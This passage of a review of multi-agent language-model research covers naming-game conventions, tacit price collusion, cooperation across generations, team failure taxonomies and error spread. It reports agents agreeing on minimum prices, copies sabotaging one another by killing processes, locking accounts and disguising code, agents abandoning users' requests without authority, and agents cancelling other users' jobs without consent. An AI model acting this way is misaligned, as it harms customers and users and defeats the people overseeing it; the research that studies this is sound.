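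*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) fits one number for the pull of the majority and another for the agents' built-in bias. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's pull stayed level or rose slightly with group size, while the bias tended to shrink. This is compatible with the simulations, since even a small bias can decide the result in groups too large for early luck to matter.

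Who meets whom can also change the result. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same recorded probabilities to simulate networks of up to 100,000 agents. GPT-4o agents agreed on "tall" over "short" in at least 99.5% of runs when any two could meet, but on "short" in at least 94.5% when each had only four fixed neighbours. The model and the words were the same in both cases, so a shared preference can't explain the difference. Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair in which the agents always reached agreement.

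A minority's position in the network also affects how large it must be to take over. In a network of 10,000 agents where a few have many connections, the median share needed was 3% if the committed agents had the most connections, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest connections.

### Newer models and mixed groups

Agents can appear to form a convention without adjusting to each other. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents based on five models matched in all of their first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. They agreed from the first move, so they could not have learned this from each other. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list for each agent, which removes this shortcut. The benchmark's results on committed minorities varied as widely as theirs. Two models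 switched when committed agents made up 20% of the group, five switched only at 30% or more, and two never switched at any share tested.

Groups can also fail to agree. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) gave 150 agents a different version of the game, in which the listener answers yes or no to a proposed word. Agents based on Phi-3 did not reach consensus at the lowest temperature, although the paper's abstract reports that groups always did. After 90,000 interactions, about seven words were still in use. These agents often answered "no" to words they already knew, and at one point held about 34 words each. They did reach consensus when the temperature was raised.

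Mixing models helps test whether agents agree only because they share the same model's habits. *KoAGE* (2026) tested whether groups would coin new Korean words and use them in common. Groups that combined GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Solar Pro 4 did so in 97% of sessions, compared with 79–100% for groups of one model. Agents therefore don't need identical weights to form shared vocabulary. However, different companies' models learn from much of the same text, and a session counted as a success even if just two agents reported the same word. With smaller open-weight models, *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) found that an agent may see another model family's convention without adopting it.

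### How prices rise without an agreement

Everyone who takes part in the naming game benefits from agreement, but firms that coordinate on high prices benefit at their customers' expense. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message, usually because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, were the first to test this with language models. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price, about 1.47, is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. These are the profits per period, with the middle row calculated from the paper's demand formula:

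| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.92 | 1.66 | 20.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

If both firms charge 1.92, B can gain 7.2 by cutting its price to 1.66 for one period. But B then loses 11.5 for each period at the competitive price, so the cut is unprofitable if A retaliates for even one period.

The agents did not know the demand formula or that their rival was a program. Each saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. They were told to seek the highest long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the prompt, running each 21 times. One repeated that profit was the main goal, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive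 level. With the version that mentioned undercutting, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods. With the other, prices were higher still and profits were close to the monopoly level.

To find out why, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The agents therefore kept prices up partly because they expected that cutting them would start a price war.

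### Whether the pricing agents really retaliate

That expectation was largely wrong on average. When a rival lowered its price by 0.10, an agent with the profit-focused prompt then lowered its own by only about 0.01. If the rival kept its price down, the fitted total response would be about 0.02. By this estimate, a firm that permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would face a rival charging about 1.87, and would earn about 39 a period instead of 33.8. The estimate comes from ordinary price movements, so agents might react more strongly to a large cut.

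When Fish and colleagues paired agents with the two prompts, the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival. The rival responded by charging less than it would have against a copy of itself, but not by enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

The high prices therefore seem to come in good part from caution that both agents started with, as well as from adjustment between them. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues with older pricing programs, which used Q-learning and had read no text, learning only from play. These programs also came to charge high prices, and they punished price cuts with temporary price wars. They settled on different prices across 1,000 identical runs. Mutual adjustment alone can thus produce high prices, but only after long training, while GPT-4 needed no such training.

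In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort and again found high prices. The average was 1.79 and the median 1.72, both well above 1.47. The effect also persisted under random changes in demand and a difference in quality between the two products. The agents in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) divided the markets between them in a game where firms choose quantities of several goods. Agents that can talk to each other may go further. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which agents used messages to collude.

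Changing the wording of the prompt weakens the effect more than any other change tested. In auctions with two bidders, agents kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit when the prompt pointed out that lower bids mean higher profits. When it instead pointed out that higher bids win more often, competition reduced their profit to 0.6%. But it is hard to predict how a particular wording will change behavior. Agents told to prefer earlier profits to later ones should worry less about price wars, yet they wrote about them more often, and prices hardly moved (1.685 compared with 1.689).

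### A town where prices hardly moved

Pricing agents can also ignore the market. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents who could work, shop and talk, some of whom owned businesses. The researchers compared two-week runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many arrivals:

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
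|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | |

Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%, and owners changed the prices of only about a dozen of the 3,981 items on sale, although so much more demand would normally lead them to raise prices and compete for workers. Households hardly reacted to money either. When 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, they still held 96.7% of it almost two weeks later, whereas people typically spend 20–50% of such a windfall.

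The town's agents rarely changed prices, but this doesn't show that language models can't respond to demand. Fish and colleagues' agents had to name a price in every period, whereas in the town, changing a price was one of 19 possible actions. Agents chose it about 18 times in some 28,000 tool calls, and if an owner did nothing, the old price stayed. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' passivity from this design, and they did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would help.

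The limited evidence points more to shared habits than to learning. Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on the economy, but six matched pairs of runs were too few to rule out a modest effect. Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome. For example, median wealth fell by 22.9%. Part of that change may reflect difficulty using the tools rather than different economic choices, because failures of the economic tools more than doubled. The agents also kept inviting each other to talk even though at least 94% of invitations failed, mostly because of a limit on simultaneous conversations that the error message explained.

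Two weeks may be too short to judge such an economy. The correlation between agents' initial and final wealth rankings was 0.96 after two weeks, but 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 in the single run that lasted 26.

### Strategies passed down to new agents

Groups can also change by replacing their members. Vallinder and Hughes studied this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), using a game in which agents take turns as donor and recipient. Each agent starts with 10 units, and the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. If a donor with 10 units gives 4 to a recipient who also has 10, the donor ends up with 6 and the recipient with 18, so giving makes the group richer but puts the donor behind the recipient.

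Only the better-scoring half of the 12 agents survive to the next generation. New agents read the survivors' advice and write their own one-sentence strategies. The weights never change, so strategies are inherited entirely through text. The prompt includes each recipient's reputation, and generosity can spread only if donors favour recipients with a good one.

According to Anagnou and Salge's summary of the results, giving rose over ten generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and declined among GPT-4o agents, while groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents often collapsed. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, whereas Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. All three models faced the same rules, so these differences must come largely from their training. But runs with the same model also differed, which suggests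 that the first generation's strategies influenced later ones.

Later work suggests that more capable models will not necessarily cooperate more. Anagnou and Salge cite a 2025 experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 series, contributed far less to a shared pool than some non-reasoning models. Punishment can also backfire. When Horiguchi and colleagues prompted agents to be very bold and vengeful in a 2024 study, nearly all the agents cheated in two of ten runs and punished those who tried to stop the cheating.

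In both the donor game and the naming game, the prompt tells agents what to maximise. Anagnou and Salge object that such experiments show that language models can sustain a norm when someone sets the payoffs, but not which norms they would form otherwise. A purchasing agent might be told only to "get a good deal", and it may also try to help the supplier's agent. How much weight it gives each aim then depends on its training, and researchers can't measure that weighting with a game whose payoffs are fixed.

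## How working teams coordinate and where they fail

Teams that write software or book appointments rarely have a payoff table, so researchers study them mainly through records of what the agents wrote and did. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 such records from seven frameworks (software packages for building teams of agents). Their taxonomy, MAST, sorts the failures into 14 types and three classes:

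| Class | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task, disobeying the role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent, acting against one's own reasoning |
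| Checking the work | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly |

In one example of the first class, a user asked for a chess program that accepted standard chess notation, and the team delivered one that required pairs of coordinates. In an example of the second, a supervisor told another agent to log in to a phone service with an email address. The agent had read that the username must be a phone number, but it used the email address without mentioning the problem. In an example of the third, a reviewer approved a chess program that ran but didn't enforce the rules of chess.

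An agent working alone can also repeat steps or stop too early, so MAST describes how multi-agent systems fail but doesn't show what using several agents adds to those failures.

The failure percentages in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* are out of date because they come from runs with GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, which newer models have since replaced. The paper's failure types remain more useful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to newer models in charge of investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, wrong checks appeared in 66% of failed runs and only 14% of successful ones. Repeated steps, the most common type in the original data, appeared in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones, so a frequent fault does not necessarily do much damage.

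Rare types of failure can matter too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels, and poor sharing of information was among the rarest. Its rarity may be due more to the tasks than to the agents, since agents that all read the same transcript have little information to withhold.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company. Clearer roles raised its success rate on programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and a redesign that included a check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. The model stayed the same, so some of the failures came from the team's design.

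### Forty-five agents searching together

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested newer models, first on a task that is easy to divide. Forty-five agents searched 15 open-source software projects for flaws. Each had its own virtual machine, but all had the same prompt and shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were real and new. For comparison, other agents searched independently, each in a part of the code the researchers had assigned.

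| Claude Mythos Preview | Independent agents | Coordinating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 310,000 | About 102,000 |

Anthropic judges the coordinating and independent agents to be comparably efficient when only finds in the core directories are counted. The coordinating agents look three times as efficient when all finds are counted, but about half of theirs were outside the core directories, and the independent agents had to stay inside them.

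Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary, but the larger search also found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so the independent agents added only nine.

The coordinating agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and chose where to look, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the forum from that of this freedom. A fairer comparison would give 45 agents the same freedom without letting them talk. The model also mattered a great deal, since coordinating agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

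### Building one product

In the search for flaws, an agent that missed one did not harm the others' work. Anthropic then gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, in which each part of the code depends on other parts. It measured how many proposed code changes the agents merged into the shared version and how much of each file came from agents other than its main contributor.

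- Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and they abandoned many of them. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes and merged few.
- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely because each kept to its own files.
- Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad because they were hard to learn, had baffling interfaces and ran at unplayable speeds. Merging more code evidently did not improve the games.

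Identical agents also tend to make the same choices at the same time. In an early version of this experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and because every agent did so, the queue became almost useless. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects less of this outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and come from different companies.

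### Prices, private facts and conflicting orders

When three to eight Claude agents sold the same product and could message each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without private messages, they still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board. These results agree with the earlier pricing experiments and show that agents can coordinate well in ways a regulator would want to prevent.

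Agents do much worse at combining what they know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong option, but facts held by only one agent showed which was right. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, at least three of the four voted for the right option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of other models did so in 17–36% of trials, and agents voting at random would do so 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

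A group like this needs to trust the one member with different information, but that trust can mislead the group if the member is lying. In a separate test, an agent made decisions using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from contradictions between them. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

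Making agents more or less trusting would improve one result and worsen the other. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found a similar trade-off. Its teams tended to average the views of experts and non-experts, and larger teams did so more. This averaging lowered their performance but also made them harder for a hostile member to mislead.

The most dramatic failures came from conflicting orders. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's processes, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own code.

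In 120 trials per model, most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 conflicts ended by force or never ended. 98% of Mythos 5 conflicts ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others and then let them back in. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which version ran fastest and let the winner keep the program. The agent working in Rust had looked for a test that seemed neutral but that Rust would probably win. The losers then ended the conflict by giving up on what their users had asked for, which they had no authority to do.

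Anthropic found that groups of agents in simulated consultancies and software teams produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

### One agent per user, or one for everyone

The three copies' orders left no room for a compromise that would satisfy everyone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied the more ordinary case in which users want different things but a reasonable compromise exists. They compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all the users, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios in four environments:

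- **Token budget.** Between 4 and 16 researchers want jobs run overnight, and the shared budget can't cover them all.
- **Merge queue.** Four users want code changes merged before a release, but the shared test machines can't process every change in time.
- **Clinic.** Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine patient and rebook them.
- **Personal assistant.** Between 4 and 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

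The researchers are releasing the 74 scenarios outside the merge queue as a benchmark, MAMUBench. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, then Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the third shows how often both the urgent and the displaced patient got an appointment.

| Environment | Coordinator | Team that can talk | Best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
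| Token budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | A lead that ranks jobs by value |
| Merge queue | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | A given order of priority, with the last change dropped (97%, 97%) |
| Clinic | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% | Stricter booking instructions (95.3%, 91.8%) |
| Personal assistant | Honours the request about twice as often as the team | | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

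With the token budget, the main problem was that many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Teams that couldn't communicate did even worse, reaching 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the group's score could improve even when an agent cancelled another user's job.

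Adding a lead helped at every team size. When the lead's instructions told it to rank jobs by value, the team beat the coordinator with 4 and 8 users, but not with 16. Teams also failed to prioritise by value in the merge queue, where their merge order agreed with the order of value for only 19–49% of pairs of changes, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator. The fix gave the agents the release manager's order of priority, so they no longer had to work it out themselves.

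When the facts about a patient in the clinic arrived in several calls from different people, GPT-5.6 Sol teams succeeded in 56.9% of cases and the coordinator in 92.6%. The gap was smaller when all the facts arrived in one call, with the teams succeeding in 92.8% of cases and the coordinator in 96.8%.

In 80% of the cases with scattered facts where an Opus 5 team missed the deadline, some agent had every fact by the end, so missing information did not explain most of Opus 5's failures. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine patient, and Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer a waiting list or other advice. Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), perhaps because they could still share information through the patients' notes.

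The successful instructions told agents to book a visit on the same day, to act on information from relatives and to finish the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, the teams did better than the coordinator, which did not have them. The result therefore shows that the team's failure could be fixed, but not that a team works better than a coordinator.

In the personal assistant environment, timing was a large part of the problem. The request reached the committing agent's inbox in at least 94% of completed team runs, but it was in that agent's context at checkout in only 47–67%. Agents that hadn't read the request honoured it far less often. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% in a plain rerun. Letting only a lead check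 out was no better than a plain rerun, so having a lead does not always help.

These scenarios all involve a scarce resource, which favours an agent that can see every request. Where users won't share their requests with one agent, a coordinator may not be an option. Still, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that developers who want to serve users with several agents should have to show that the extra agents help.

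### Measuring the cost of coordination

A team can also do worse when its members want exactly the same thing. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured this loss on 32 puzzles that one agent can usually solve:

Tax = (score of one agent with the whole puzzle) − (score of two copies with part of it each)

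Across 11 models, ranging from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5, pairs of agents scored on average 28% lower than a single agent, such as a drop from 0.90 to 0.65. Weaker models lost more, up to about half of the single agent's score. Losses were largest on spatial puzzles, such as mazes, and smallest on constraint puzzles, such as timetables. On constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone.

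To test whether two partial views are harder to use than one complete view, Sun and colleagues gave both partial views to a single agent. It earned 93–99% of the score it got with the complete puzzle. Combining the views was therefore easy, and 80–86% of the loss came from having to combine them through conversation.

They identified four steps that failed conversations often lacked:

1. **Grounding claims in what an agent has seen.** One agent swapped the rows and columns of its map and reported walls that weren't there.
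2. **Asking the partner for missing facts.** In a logic puzzle, two agents took turns announcing clues and never asked a question. They got one of 12 answers right.
3. **Combining both views before deciding.** In a maze, a pair agreed on one move and then ended the conversation.
4. **Working through the answer again.** One agent drew a combined map with a wall on it, proposed a route through that wall and finished in the same message, before its partner could object.

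Adding an instruction for each of the four steps recovered about 38% of the tax, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Without the instruction to rework the answer, the other three recovered only about 10%. Conversations shortened from an average of 18.2 turns to 15.9, so the agents didn't improve just by talking more. But most of the tax remained, and Sun and colleagues tested only pairs of agents on puzzles.

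### How one error spreads

If nobody reworks the answer, a partner's mistake becomes the next agent's starting point. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i currently relies on a particular false claim. After one more round it becomes

sᵢ(next) = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − Π(1 − βsⱼ)]

The product runs over the agents j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one such message persuades the agent, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.37 to teams in which everyone reads everyone. At that value, an agent that reads an error from one colleague has a 37% chance of adopting it. If four colleagues repeat the error, the chance is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%. The formula treats the four messages as independent, even if all four agents got the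 claim from the same source.

While few agents hold the claim, it tends to spread if

βρ > δ

where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly its connections can amplify a signal. If each of five agents reads the other four, ρ is 4. The fitted δ for such teams was 0.025, far below 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, so an error should spread quickly.

The test doesn't suit a team arranged in a chain where messages pass only forwards. In such a chain ρ is 0, so the condition is never met, but an error can still travel the whole length of the chain. With the fitted β of 0.92, the second agent has a 92% chance of adopting the first agent's error, and the third has an 85% chance one round later.

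Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions and followed it through six frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on it, including in some teams with a reviewer. In teams built around a hub, the starting point made a large difference:

| Framework | Error starts at the hub | Error starts at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% adopt it | 15.9% |
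| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |

An orchestrator therefore protects the team from a worker's mistakes but passes its own mistakes to the whole team. These rates may overstate how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because an agent has good reason to believe the instructions it is given.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. A correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one at step 6 came after 3.9. But this measure counts the work done before the correction, so it would rise even if late corrections were as effective as early ones.

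### Failures that learning did not cause

None of these experiments trained the agents during the task, and the failures did not depend on anything carried over from earlier tasks. Some failures were present from the start, such as choosing the same branch name or offering an urgent patient a place on a waiting list. Others, such as the price agreements, the sabotage and the spread of a false notice, developed as agents reacted to what they read. This second group involves in-context learning, but clearing the context would erase what the agents had learned.

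Lasting changes to an agent's weights or memory can cause failures that did not occur before. The lazy agents described earlier contributed before training and stopped contributing during it. An agent that misuses a stored lesson can also fail at a task it used to solve. A developer can test for such failures by rerunning the task with the original weights and an empty memory. If the team still fails as often, lasting learning is not needed to explain the failure.

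The distinction affects which remedy will work. Deleting notes won't help agents that never had any, and a better division of roles may not last if training rewards one agent for doing all the work.

### What has reduced these failures

A dash marks a remedy that none of the experiments described tested for that failure.

| Failure | Newer or stronger models | Better structure or instructions | Team training |
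|---|---|---|---|
| Not using each other's private facts | Large improvement with Mythos 5 | Recovered about 38% of the loss in puzzles | Small improvement |
| Abandoned changes to shared code | Large improvement | Assigned roles made little difference | — |
| Nobody setting priorities | Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5, but still trailed a coordinator | Large improvement | — |
| Acting before reading messages | Common in all four models tested | Large improvement | — |
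| Fighting over conflicting orders | More truces, though often after force | — | Reciprocity in small bargaining games |
| Spreading a false claim | Better at spotting a lying source | Screening claims kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs | — |

The evidence that stronger models coordinate better comes mostly from comparing Claude models with each other. It also varies by task. Mythos Preview merged its code by avoiding shared files, while Sonnet 5, a smaller model, managed to share files and merge its code. Structural fixes have the clearest support, because the researchers changed the structure and kept the model the same. But each fix addressed one fault, which someone had to diagnose first.

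The evidence for team training comes from much smaller models. For example, CoSIR's rewards for useful messages led Qwen3-8B agents to disclose only slightly more of their private facts in one task. Nobody in these studies trained agents on the shared-budget or clinic tasks, although programs score both and those scores could be used as rewards. In the budget task, teams usually scored higher when agents cancelled other users' jobs without asking, so training on the group's score alone could teach agents to do this more often.
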